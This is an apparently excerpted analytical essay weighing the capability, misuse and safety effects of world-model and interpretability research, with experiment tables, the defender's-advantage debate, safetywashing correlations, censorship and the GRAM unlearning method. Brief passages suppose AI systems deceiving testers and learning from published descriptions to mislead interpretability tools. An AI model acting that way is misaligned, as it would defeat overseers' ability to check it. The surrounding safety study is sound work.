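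Vafa and colleagues therefore added two stricter tests. If two routes reach the same corner with the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they reach different corners, it should identify continuations that are legal from one but not the other. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

| Training routes | Same position recognised | Different positions told apart | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
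|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with random changes | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

This is the experiment that Quanta described as blocking 1% of the streets. The shortest routes had about 40 turns on average, so replacing 1% of turns puts at least one detour in roughly a third of the routes. The share of valid routes fell by almost that much, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

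Even the random-walk network seemed to have learned a bad map. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They then reconstructed a map from true routes with errors added at the same rate. This map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors alone didn't explain the result.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and came to a different conclusion. They found a distinct pattern of activity for almost every intersection. In 200 test scenes, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for another corner one move from the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new corner 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection.

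On their account, this network has a good map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position on it. Its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap because they share a small space. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the pattern for the true position weakens and another can become stronger. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at a different intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct pattern, success under heavy detours rose from 63% to 72%. This requires knowing the taxi's true position, so it helps diagnose the fault but isn't a practical fix.

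The original conclusion still holds for the shortest-route network. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the taxi's position at only 13% of intersections. Training data made the largest difference in their comparisons, probably because random walks include streets that sensible routes leave out.

Besides the taxi networks, which are not LLMs, Vafa and colleagues tested LLMs on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. Yet when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about what could come next, and it scored only 21% on the equivalent of the same-position test. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results don't show how large the gap is in current models.

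Developers could use a world-model method to narrow such a gap by training the LLM to predict an environment's next state, connecting it to a separate world model, or changing the LLM's internal representations.

### Training an LLM to predict what happens next

An LLM can learn to predict an environment in the same way that it learns to predict text. Write s for what the environment shows and a for an action. The probability of a whole record of interaction is then

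p(a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, … | s₀) = p(a₁ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₁) × p(a₂ | s₀, a₁, s₁) × …

The LLM learns what to do from the factors that predict actions and what will happen from the factors that predict states. Zhu points out that the usual training objective can therefore teach both at once. This is convenient for developers but makes it harder to tell which kind of learning caused an improvement.

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes the Code World Model, an LLM with 32 billion parameters built with this method. Ordinary training on code shows an LLM what programs look like. To also teach the model what programs do, the team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the variables after each line. If a program sets a total to 0, then adds 3 and then 4, the record shows the total as 0, 3 and 7. The team also collected 3 million records of LLM agents working on software,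 with each command or edit followed by the computer's response. After ordinary training on 8 trillion tokens, the model trained on another 5 trillion, 30% of which came from these world-model data.

The best evidence for the effect of the data comes from smaller models. Several versions of an 8-billion-parameter model received the same amount of training but different data in the last trillion tokens. For some versions, that data also included pull requests, which are programmers' proposed changes to a project.

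| Special data included | Predicting a program's output | Finding an input that gives a stated output | Fixing real bugs (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and execution records | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, execution records and agent records | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

The execution records are the purest form of world-model training here. Training on them raised output prediction by 29 points but did not improve bug fixing. This is a reason to doubt premise 3, since an LLM can become much better at predicting an environment without becoming more useful in it.

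Training on the agent records did improve bug fixing, by 3.7 points. But the agents were larger LLMs, and the new model learned to predict both their actions and the computer's responses. The team left a random half of the responses out of the training loss because they were too repetitive. Some of the gain may therefore come from imitating stronger programmers. A version trained only on the responses would have helped to separate the effect of imitation from the effect of learning how the computer responds.

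The full 32-billion-parameter model fixed 53.9% of the bugs in a single attempt, and 65.8% when it could generate several solutions and choose among them. These scores were strong for a model of its size in 2025, but there was no full-sized version without the world-model data, so they don't show how much the data contributed.

Both kinds of record are readable text, but the internals of the LLM trained on them are as opaque as any other LLM's. The team also had another LLM rewrite millions of execution records as ordinary prose, hoping that what the model learned from them would transfer more easily to other tasks. If that worked, the more readable data would have caused part of the gain, but the comparison above doesn't test this separately.

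*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) isolated world-model learning better by training LLMs to predict only the environment's responses. It used two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and five text environments, including a simulated household, science experiments, a text adventure and an online shop. GPT-4o generated the training records by acting in these four environments, with 40,000 episodes in each of the first three and 70,000 in the shop. The records included both failed and successful episodes.

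In the household, the trained 7-billion-parameter model predicted the exact response 99.9% of the time. The best general-purpose LLM tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples in its prompt, scored 77%. In the shop, the trained model scored 79% and the best prompted LLM 66%. Scoring by exact wording favours a model that has seen thousands of responses in the right format, so the difference in understanding is probably smaller than the difference in scores.

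Predicting one step (being a "predictor", in Chu and colleagues' terms) is easier than simulating a whole task (being a "simulator"). If any error ruined the task, a model that predicts each step correctly 79% of the time would get through ten steps only about 9% of the time. To measure performance on whole tasks directly, Li, Wang and colleagues let agents complete tasks inside the world model, replayed the same actions in the real environment, and divided the success rate by that of agents that acted in the real environment from the start. The ratio was 96% in the household and 67% in the shop. Most of the shop's errors came from its varied search results. With one agent, supplying real search results at the start raised the ratio from 56% to nearly 100%.

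The shop also provides the clearest measurement of how much an agent gains from a world model. Buying ends the task, so a wrong purchase is final. Before buying, each agent used the world model to predict whether the purchase would succeed, and kept shopping if it predicted failure. With up to two checks, all seven agents did better, by 4.6 percentage points on average. GPT-4 Turbo, which rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, accounted for almost half of the total gain, and the median gain was 2.5 points. Allowing more than two checks didn't reliably improve results further.

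In that experiment the agent consulted a second LLM, but Li, Wang and colleagues also gave the agent itself world-model training. One group of models learned first to predict the environment, then to imitate successful agents, and was finally trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison group skipped the first stage. The models with world-model training ended with higher success rates in both environments tested. This is direct evidence for premise 3, although these models also had more total training on the environment, which may explain some of the difference.

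The gain again came with readability, but readability did not obviously cause it. The world model's predictions are sentences that a shopper could read, though only another LLM read them in the experiment, and the method does not make the network's internals clearer. Such results support a worry about world models in general, and a ban on interpretability research would not affect the method.

### Attaching a program that the LLM can consult

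An attached world model can be fully readable if it is an ordinary computer program. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) contrasts this design with using an LLM to predict each step. Once the LLM has written the program, anyone can inspect, rerun and check it without the LLM.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), from Google DeepMind, applies the idea to board and card games:

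1. The LLM reads the rules of a game and some sample play, and writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, works out the position after each move, and recognises the end of the game.
2. A standard search algorithm uses the program to play out many imagined games from the current position.
3. The algorithm chooses the move that leads to the best results.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduces this for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. The LLM revised its programs until they predicted the next position with 100% accuracy. In Connect Four, the program with search won 29 games to 1 against the same LLM choosing its own moves. The LLM calls for all the paper's experiments cost about $2.

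The winning player had a search algorithm and the losing one didn't, so this result doesn't show that the readable program caused the win. A fairer test of readability would give the same search to an opaque world model. DeepMind's earlier MuZero searched with an opaque learned model and reached superhuman strength at board games, so a player can search well without a readable model.

If we replaced every name in the finished Connect Four program with random letters, people would find it much harder to read, but it would play exactly the same moves. The search needs a model that is accurate and takes little compute to run.

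Readability probably matters more while the LLM is writing the program. If a prediction is wrong, the LLM can find the faulty rule and change it, which would be harder with scrambled names and impossible by reading a network's weights. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) relies heavily on this kind of revision. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games whose rules the player must discover. The agent writes its current guess at the rules as Python code, checks it against everything it has seen, and replaces special cases with simpler general rules. Of the systems discussed here, this one comes closest to Ruthenis's plan for a short, readable description of the world, and readability plausibly contributes to its performance. Measuring that contribution would require comparing it with an agent that learns the same games equally fast but keeps its model in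 an unreadable form.

These systems work only if the program is correct. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) states this as an assumption, and according to the title of the Connect Four paper, even a verified program can lose. This could happen if a program predicts every sampled move correctly but omits diagonal wins because no sample game ended with one. The search would then fail to avoid diagonal defeats. Card games are harder because the program must also propose hidden hands that fit what a player has seen.

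Outside games, the main difficulty is that many environments have no short set of rules. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that it is often hard to capture everything an environment does in code alone. A program can easily represent a shop's basket and checkout, but the shop's search results depend on thousands of products and their descriptions. The trained LLM in the previous section also had difficulty predicting these results, but it could attempt a prediction.

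An attached program also improves the LLM only in the program's own domain. If a chatbot company connected its LLM to the power-grid group's forecasting software, the chatbot could give much better answers about failing lines but would be no better at law or chemistry. For premise 3, attaching a program is the easiest way for a readable model to benefit an LLM, but the gain is narrower than in the original story, where the company's next model learned more from all of its data.

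### Changing the LLM's own representation

For a broader gain, developers would have to change how the LLM itself represents the text it processes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) does this with an extra training task. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so ordinary training does little to make it keep a summary of the situation. After "north, north, east", it can work out its location from the three moves each time instead of storing it.

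Their method, NextLat, adds a small network during training. This network takes the transformer's internal state h at one token, together with the next token x, and tries to predict the transformer's next internal state:

hₜ, xₜ₊₁ → hₜ₊₁

If h records the current corner, the small network needs only the next turn to work out the new one. If h leaves it out, the prediction will often be wrong, so training pushes the transformer to include it. Teoh and colleagues proved that when both the next token and the next state are predicted perfectly, h contains everything in the earlier text that is relevant to the future. This is because one can start from h, predict a token, use it to predict the next h, and repeat to the end of the text without looking back at what came before.

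Beckmann and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on random taxi walks, using models of the same size. The share of street connections they could read from the network's activity rose from 82% to 95%, and the network lost track of its position about half as often. But its navigation again improved much less than its internal map, with success under heavy detours rising only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

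The method, designed to give a language model a better world model, also applies to ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues report that language models using it do better on reasoning, planning and language modelling, and generate text up to 3.3 times as fast. The speedup comes from using the small network to draft several tokens, which the transformer then checks together.

But NextLat does not make the model easier to read. Its internal state is still a long list of numbers, and Beckmann and colleagues had to search for the map in it with the usual interpretability tools. A company interested only in performance would want this kind of world model, which is compact but not readable. By contrast, weight sparsity and Steerling's concept layer do make an LLM's internals readable, but both seem to reduce its capability to some extent.

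So premise 3 is plausible for world-model methods in general, though much of the evidence comes from small models and the practical gains are often modest. For readable methods, the evidence supports the premise only when the world model is a program attached to the LLM, and only where a program can capture the rules. Nobody has yet shown that making an LLM's own world model more readable makes the LLM more capable.

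### Gains that tests of the base model miss

An attached world model raises a problem for regulation even if its benefits are narrow. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI governance relies too much on rules for the base model, the trained LLM before anyone builds a product around it. These rules assume that the model's training data and computing power largely determine what it can do, so developers test it before release and base safeguards on the results.

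Capability can also come from tools, elaborate prompts, teams of agents and similar additions. Goemans and colleagues call these improvements "systems gain". Their main example is Big Sleep, in which Google connected an LLM to a code browser and a debugger. Big Sleep became the first LLM agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Further gains can come from using more computation to answer each question, or from data and equipment that the original developer didn't have.

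Attaching a world model to an LLM produces a systems gain, and searching with that model adds a gain from extra computation. In the Connect Four experiment, a test of the base LLM would have found a very weak player, but the same LLM, with identical weights, wrote the program that beat it 29 games to 1. The attached model can also come from someone else. In the shop experiment, a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model improved the results of LLMs from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and none of those companies needed to change its LLM or know about it.

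Goemans and colleagues give three reasons why it is hard to govern additions to an LLM through rules on the base model. The additions usually cost little compared with training an LLM. Once someone publishes a successful design, others can copy it freely, even if the LLM stays private. Developers also can't test every addition before release, because many don't exist yet. All three reasons would apply to a published method for building readable world models, provided that the resulting model is cheap to build and run.

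World-model training inside the LLM, as in the Code World Model and NextLat, changes the model's weights, so tests before release can detect any new ability. A rule for base models could therefore cover these methods but miss an attached program that produces a larger gain on a particular task.

Critics reply that the base model still limits what any addition can achieve, so it remains the best place to apply rules. Goemans and colleagues agree that base models still need rules, but argue that as more capable LLMs become widely available, more people can reach dangerous results by building on them. They expect simple additions to matter less as LLMs improve, and complex ones to matter more. The shop results fit the expectation about simple additions. GPT-4o mini, the weakest agent, never gained more than 1.6 points from checking its purchases, and GPT-5 never gained more than 2.8, while agents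 in between improved the most. It is unknown whether a detailed world model of something like a power grid would behave like a simple addition or a complex one.

One of their proposed remedies is to make the companies that build powerful systems around an LLM test the whole system. Readability would help, because an inspector could open an attached program and see whether it simulates a board game or a chemical plant, which would be much harder with an opaque network. But the inspector would first have to know that the program exists, and a private user who attaches one to a downloaded LLM has no reason to report it.

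## When a capability gain counts as a dual-use risk

A more capable LLM is not in itself a harm, so Premise 4 adds the claim that the extra capability does more damage than the extra understanding prevents. In the power-grid story, whether that is true depends on how much the chatbot company's next model improves, who can use it, how soon the company would have found the method on its own, and what grid operators gain from software they can check. If the company would have found the method within a month, publication gave it the improvement only a month early, while the operators may have a readable forecast that nobody else would have built for them.

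### The defender's advantage

Nearly every technology can be used for good or harm, but some mainly help defenders, such as stronger walls, and others mainly help attackers, such as knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022) that most interpretability research mainly helps defenders.

He draws the comparison from biosecurity, where some researchers make a virus more dangerous to learn how to defend against it. If they succeed, the more dangerous virus certainly exists, but a vaccine may never follow. An attacker could alter the virus to escape the vaccine. Even an unaltered virus could infect much of the world within about 100 days, before anyone had made and distributed enough doses. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses is a better option, because it protects against many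 threats and doesn't require creating one first. Masks and ventilation are safer still, because they would hardly help someone start a pandemic.

Hobbhahn gives six reasons for thinking interpretability is more like ventilation than like the modified virus. One is that the safety benefits take less extra work. If engineers could easily read a network, they could act on a warning at once, for instance by switching the network off. Someone who wanted a stronger network would still have to turn what they read into a better design. He also thinks interpretability is more necessary for safety than for capability. A company can improve a model by keeping changes that raise its score, without knowing why they work. But a good score doesn't prove that the model has learned the right concept, or that it isn't deceiving its testers.

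Hobbhahn's other reasons concern the tools themselves. They work on small networks as well as large ones, so nobody has to build a more powerful system to develop them. Engineers can use them during training, before deployment. Methods for one kind of network often carry over to another, as the study of circuits did from image networks to LLMs. If the tools become fast and automatic, engineers could also watch for dangerous circuits as they form, though he is unsure whether this will be realistic soon.

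These reasons apply better to tools for examining existing networks than to new world models. The standalone model that Ruthenis wants to build would itself be a new capability. The route through prediction also needs no extra design work, because a readable model that predicts better is already the improvement. The reasons do apply well to weight-sparse transformers, which need so much computation that no company would copy them for their performance. The defender's advantage is therefore weakest for the kind of work that would make premise 1a true.

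Hobbhahn accepts that there are exceptions. He thinks a detailed understanding of one narrow phenomenon may have almost no defender's advantage, and gives Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking as an example. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. If the analysis revealed what makes a network generalise quickly, others could change their training methods so that their networks generalise sooner. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability work worried him least, because it dealt with toy models far from the best systems. Hobbhahn agreed that publishing the analysis was right on balance.

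He expects the advantage to disappear when researchers learn how to improve a system without learning why the improvement works. He compares this to scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. Scaling laws help companies build stronger models but explain little about what happens inside them.

A commenter also warned that later AI systems may train on online descriptions of a tool and learn how to mislead it. Publishing the description would then reduce the tool's safety benefit, regardless of how publishing affected capability.

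### Reading a model without steering it

Critics of interpretability research apply a stricter test by asking whether the work gives people more control over an AI system. They consider a better understanding of a network's reasoning dangerous if nobody can reliably use it to change that reasoning, because companies can still use it to build stronger models. They consider tools for steering a model less dangerous, along with changes that make it safer but somewhat less capable.

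The critics also doubt that results can be shared safely. A laboratory that tells nobody can't help anyone else make AI safer. If it tells only the leading companies, they may use the findings to improve their products, and if it publishes, every company can do the same. The critics show that every choice carries some risk, but they don't compare the sizes of the risks and benefits. They also undervalue the ability to detect danger. An operator who can't make a dangerous AI safe may still be able to switch it off, as Hobbhahn suggests.

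The critics have a better argument from the field's record, which is that if interpretability helped safety more than capability, we would expect companies to have changed their plans because of something they found inside a model. Potts, who defends the field, had no example of this in 2025, although he had several examples of engineering successes.

*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023), a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, compares different kinds of interpretability instead of judging the whole field.

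| Safer | Riskier | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what an AI values | Finding out how it plans | Developers could use knowledge of its plans to improve its planning |
| Explanations for people | Explanations for an AI | An AI that understood itself could improve itself more easily |
| Details of one specific model | Findings that apply widely | Narrow findings are less likely to help anyone build a stronger model |

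The last row and Hobbhahn's view that general methods have the clearer advantage can both be true, because he compares benefits with risks, while Mckernon and Shovelain ask how large the risk is. A study of one toy model can be nearly harmless and still have a poor balance of benefit to risk if it does almost nothing for safety.

A general, readable world model would be on the riskier side of this table because it would apply widely and a planner would use it to predict the effects of its actions. A readable model of a single power grid would be less worrying because it has fewer other uses.

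Mckernon and Shovelain's hardest case is symbol grounding, or connecting the symbols inside an AI to the things they stand for. This is close to what Ruthenis wants. They think symbol grounding could help people specify human values to an AI, but that the lack of it might also be what limits current systems, in which case solving it would remove that limit. The research would add less risk if more computing power would overcome the limit anyway. A commenter replied that a grounded system might be more capable and still easier to control than a weaker system without grounding. Nobody has tested that claim on a powerful system, and much of premise 4 depends on it for readable world models.

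Mckernon and Shovelain also cite evidence that interpretability has already raised capability, but their main example is weak. It is DeepMind's Chinchilla, a language model that outperformed its competitors after researchers discovered a new pattern in scaling laws. The researchers found that pattern by comparing the performance of many models, not by examining a model's internals.

### Weighing months against months

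An invented example makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that publishing a method has a 10% chance of bringing more capable AI forward by six months, and a 30% chance of bringing a useful safety technique forward by three. On average, publication then speeds up

capability by 0.10 × 6 = 0.6 months

safety by 0.30 × 3 = 0.9 months

If a month of each is worth the same, publication has a net benefit of 0.3 months. But if the chance of speeding up capability is 15%, the benefit and harm are equal, since 0.15 × 6 is also 0.9. Above 15%, publication does net harm. Hardly anyone could tell a 10% chance from a 20% chance when looking at a new idea, so two careful people could easily disagree about whether to publish it.

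A month of safety progress may also not be worth the same as a month of capability acceleration. Someone who thinks safety research is far behind might want two months of safety progress to make up for each month of capability acceleration.

| Months of safety progress needed to offset one month of capability | Chance of faster capability at which publication breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% |
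| 1 | 15% |
| 1.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 7.5% |

Even a fixed exchange rate may be too simple, because a safety technique has to be ready before the systems that need it. If the technique is on course to arrive two months late, and the two possible speed-ups are independent, publication gives it a 27% chance of arriving in time. This is the 30% chance of faster safety multiplied by the 90% chance that capability doesn't speed up. If the technique is instead on course to arrive two months early, publication can't help and creates a 10% chance that it will be late. Publication is therefore a good idea in the first case and a bad idea in the second, even though the averages are the same.

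Mckernon and Shovelain quote an anonymous expert who believes that any slowdown in capability is important. A commenter disagreed, saying that it depends on the capability. A slightly stronger LLM that was also better at making itself understandable to people would probably improve safety. The calculation leaves this distinction out because it uses a single number of months.

### What companies would have found anyway

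The calculation should count only how much sooner a gain arrives because of publication. Suppose the chatbot company would need 12 months to discover the power-grid group's method by itself and another 6 to build it into a product. If the group publishes, the company has its better product after 6 months instead of 18, so the calculation should count 12 months.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) write in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that general capability is obviously not a neglected field. Mckernon and Shovelain suspect that commercially minded researchers vastly outnumber those who work on safety. They conclude that safety researchers could leave interpretability without changing much about how cautiously others do it. But the same imbalance suggests that, with more people looking for them, companies would soon find many of the capability gains without the original research, while the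 safety benefits might take much longer to appear. This is a reason to expect publication to do less harm than a list of its possible uses would suggest.

AI companies now use their own AI systems for part of their research, and how this affects the argument depends on what the systems do. If they mainly write code and run experiments, a company can test many published ideas that its staff would never have had time to try, so a published method is more likely to raise capability. If the systems also produce good research ideas, the company needs publications less.

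Suppose that AI systems make both discovery and engineering three times as fast. The company would then find the method in 4 months and build it in 2, so publication would bring the product forward by 4 months instead of 12. But if the whole field is moving three times as fast, those 4 months contain as much progress as 12 did before. Publication would still put the company just as far ahead of where it would otherwise have been. This effect shrinks only if automation speeds up discovery more than everything else.

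Automated research also makes it harder to distinguish explanations for people from explanations for an AI. Researchers have already used GPT-4 to explain the behaviour of individual neurons in the older GPT-2. If Ruthenis succeeded in describing the world in Python, an LLM that writes code could presumably read the description too, and much faster than a person. It may be impossible to make a model readable to people without also making it readable to an AI.

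### Measuring both sides

Guesses about timing are hard to check, so Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to measure how a method affects both safety and general ability. A safety measure might be how well a model detects unusual inputs, and a measure of general ability might be its accuracy at recognising images. One of their examples of a mixed effect is a better world model, which makes an agent more capable but may also help it foresee and avoid unintended consequences.

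Their standard is that research should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point on a capability test comes with half a point on a safety test. If a new method adds 4 points of capability and 5 points of safety, 2 of the safety points would be expected from any equally large gain in capability. Only the other 3 count as progress in the balance between safety and capability. More cautious researchers could look for methods that leave capability unchanged.

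Some safety researchers object that they need more capable systems to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers can study plenty of important problems now, and that others will build the more capable systems anyway.

The proposal requires a safety measure that is not a capability measure under another name. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this is the case. Hendrycks was one of them, so the study is not an independent check on his proposal, but its method is easy to follow:

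1. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum on which the models differed most. For chat models, it captured about 71% of the variation in the original scores.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

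The agreement is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. With four models, swapping the middle two lowers it to 80%. For comparison, agreement among the general-ability tests averaged about 68%.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a higher score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
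| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Showing less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knowing less that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress in safety. The last row shows the opposite problem, in which more capable models also contain more knowledge that an attacker could use.

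Small details of how a measure scores uncertainty can change how closely it tracks accuracy. Suppose one forecaster always gives a 60% chance of being right and is right 60% of the time, while another gives 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, also rewards being right more often, so it is 0.24 for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the second, where lower is better. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the measure of calibration error had only 20.1%.

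Ren and colleagues left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks. We therefore don't know how closely readability tracks capability across models. Their correlations also compare different models, most of them now old, and don't show what happens when engineers apply a method to one model. For that, it is more useful to record both sides for each method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest. Several of the experiments in earlier sections allow a rough version:

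| Method | Readability, control or truthfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Circuits about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same loss | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for the same capability |
| Practice at responding to concepts, in Steerling-8B | Better text when people steer the model | Average accuracy 51.9%, against 52.0% without the practice |
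| Features as rewards | 10% fewer hallucinations from the trained model alone | About the same on standard benchmarks |
| NextLat | No easier to read | Better reasoning and planning, and text up to 3.3 times as fast |

The methods that improved readability or control either left capability about the same or needed far more compute to reach it, and the largest capability gain came from a method that didn't aim at readability. H3 and Mamba are the main exceptions, since research on circuits helped inspire them. So premise 4 fails for most of the readable methods so far, because they have added little capability that could be used for harm. The hallucination result is harder to classify, because a chatbot that makes fewer false claims is both safer and a better product.

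### Censorship

Misuse has to be judged separately. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor’s Toolkit*, argue that the methods developers use to stop an LLM from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre, because the methods work for whatever values the people in charge choose.

A censor can intervene at three points. Filtering the training data changes what the model learns, but is practical only for someone with the resources to train it from scratch. Further training costs less, and its effects last, though an expert may be able to undo them. Hidden instructions and output filters are cheap and quick to change, but leave what the model has learned intact.

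Chinese companies reportedly filter politically sensitive material out of their training data. China's internet regulator reportedly requires them to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's chatbot. Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions, and some of the changes also led it to praise Hitler.

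Ball and Hackemann don't discuss interpretability, but some of its tools would be useful for censorship. A company that can suppress a named concept in a model like Steerling could suppress the concept of a political movement as easily as that of a poison. This would act on the model's internals more directly than hidden instructions do, and it would need no retraining. But governments and companies that want to censor LLMs already have effective tools, so the extra harm from a new one may be small. Governments can also ban a foreign model outright, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge.

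Readability could also help detect censorship, because an inspector with access to a readable model could look for suppressed concepts, while a user who gets a slanted answer may never suspect it. Ball and Hackemann want companies to disclose their alignment methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They also call for tests of political bias and missing information that don't need the company's cooperation, since the censor may be the company itself or the state that regulates it. They oppose stopping alignment research, because LLMs without safeguards would make it much easier for criminals to harm people.

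### Weapons and power grids

The military concerns are mostly about separate world models of physical environments, not LLMs. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses three uses. A general model of physical systems could help a state develop missiles with fewer tests and less specialist software. World models could also help drones navigate by their own sensors when an enemy jams GPS, and help attackers learn how an industrial plant would respond to their interference.

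Zhang and colleagues add that countries with little combat experience could rehearse operations in unfamiliar conditions, but they warn that a simulation can make a weapon or plan look readier than it is. Tran reports evidence for this concern from a test of video models, in which realistic images and an understanding of physics were essentially uncorrelated. A state that trusted such a model could end up with a missile that fails outside the simulation. Zhang and colleagues say that a general-purpose world model capable of reliable planning across varied real environments is still a research goal, so the more ambitious military uses remain speculative.

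The military risk in these uses comes from the model's accurate predictions, whether or not people can interpret it. Tran calls the JEPA family of world models, which includes LeJEPA, inherently opaque and considers this dangerous because nobody can inspect a model's reasoning when it fails. "Inherently" may be too strong, since DSReg recovered separate, meaningful variables from models of this kind.

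Attacks on infrastructure are different because, as Tran points out, understanding a control system well enough to cause a particular physical effect is often harder than breaking into it. A saboteur who obtained the power-grid group's readable model could use it to work out which line to attack, which would be harder with an opaque model. This is the clearest case in which readability itself adds to the risk of misuse. However, the danger comes from the finished model of a real grid, and the group could publish its training method without releasing that model.

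### An off switch for hazardous knowledge

Developers can also use a model's structure to limit misuse. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that the company AE Studio developed in collaboration with Anthropic. It addresses a weakness of current safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests or block its answers, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the model, and someone who gets past the safeguards can still reach it. Developers can instead filter that knowledge out of the training data, but they would then have to train a second model for trusted users who need it, such as vaccine researchers.

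The method, called GRAM, keeps each kind of hazardous knowledge in a part of the network that developers can remove:

1. Developers add extra neurons to every layer of a transformer and divide them into modules, such as one for virology and one for cybersecurity.
2. When the model trains on ordinary text, it learns in the usual way.
3. When it trains on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology module changes. The general weights stay fixed.
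4. After training, developers can delete the virology module or leave it in for trusted users.

With four modules, each either present or absent, one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

Tests of GRAM used children's stories first, and then a mixture of web text, code and scientific papers. In the second, more realistic test, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed its knowledge roughly as well as never training on it, without making the model worse at other things. GRAM was also about as resistant as filtering the training data to attempts to restore the knowledge by training on a small amount of harmful data, while a method that suppresses knowledge after training was easy to reverse. The results held at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the difference between having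 a module and not having it grew with size.

These results are preliminary. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products. The method also doesn't make the knowledge readable, because developers know which neurons hold the virology knowledge but not what each one does. It doesn't address acceleration either, because the model keeps its general ability.

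A censor could also use GRAM. Ball and Hackemann worry that companies may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone because a separate version for each country costs too much. With GRAM, a company could put a forbidden part of history in its own module and delete that module only for the country that demands its removal. Users in that country could not recover the knowledge with any prompt, while users elsewhere would still have it.

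Anthropic acknowledges that some hazardous knowledge may also be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate the two. Sometimes the same knowledge is both useful and dangerous. A grid operator and a saboteur both want to know which failed line would black out a city. Deleting that knowledge from an LLM would protect the grid from the saboteur but deny help to the operator, so developers would still have to decide who gets the version that includes it.

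## Deciding what to publish and whom to tell

Premise 5 is that restricting the work would reduce the harm with acceptable downsides. The mildest restriction is to control who hears about a result. A researcher can keep a result private, share it with a few people or publish it, without waiting for a law or a licence.

Wrongly publishing a paper is much harder to correct than wrongly holding it back. A group can still publish a withheld paper next year, but it can't take back a published one, because someone may have saved a copy, and a reader who remembers the idea can rebuild the method from scratch.

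### Sorting findings by risk

Marius Hobbhahn, who made the case for the defender's advantage, also considers what to do about the exceptions in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023). He and Lawrence Chan reject any general rule and want researchers to compare how easily a finding advances alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) with how easily it advances capability. They recommend sharing work widely if it has little capability potential, and starting with a few trusted people and organisations if it has a lot.

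They favour publishing by default. Alignment is probably too hard for isolated groups to solve, newcomers can't read documents that circulate privately, and academics need papers for their careers. People also check their work more carefully when they expect strangers to read it.

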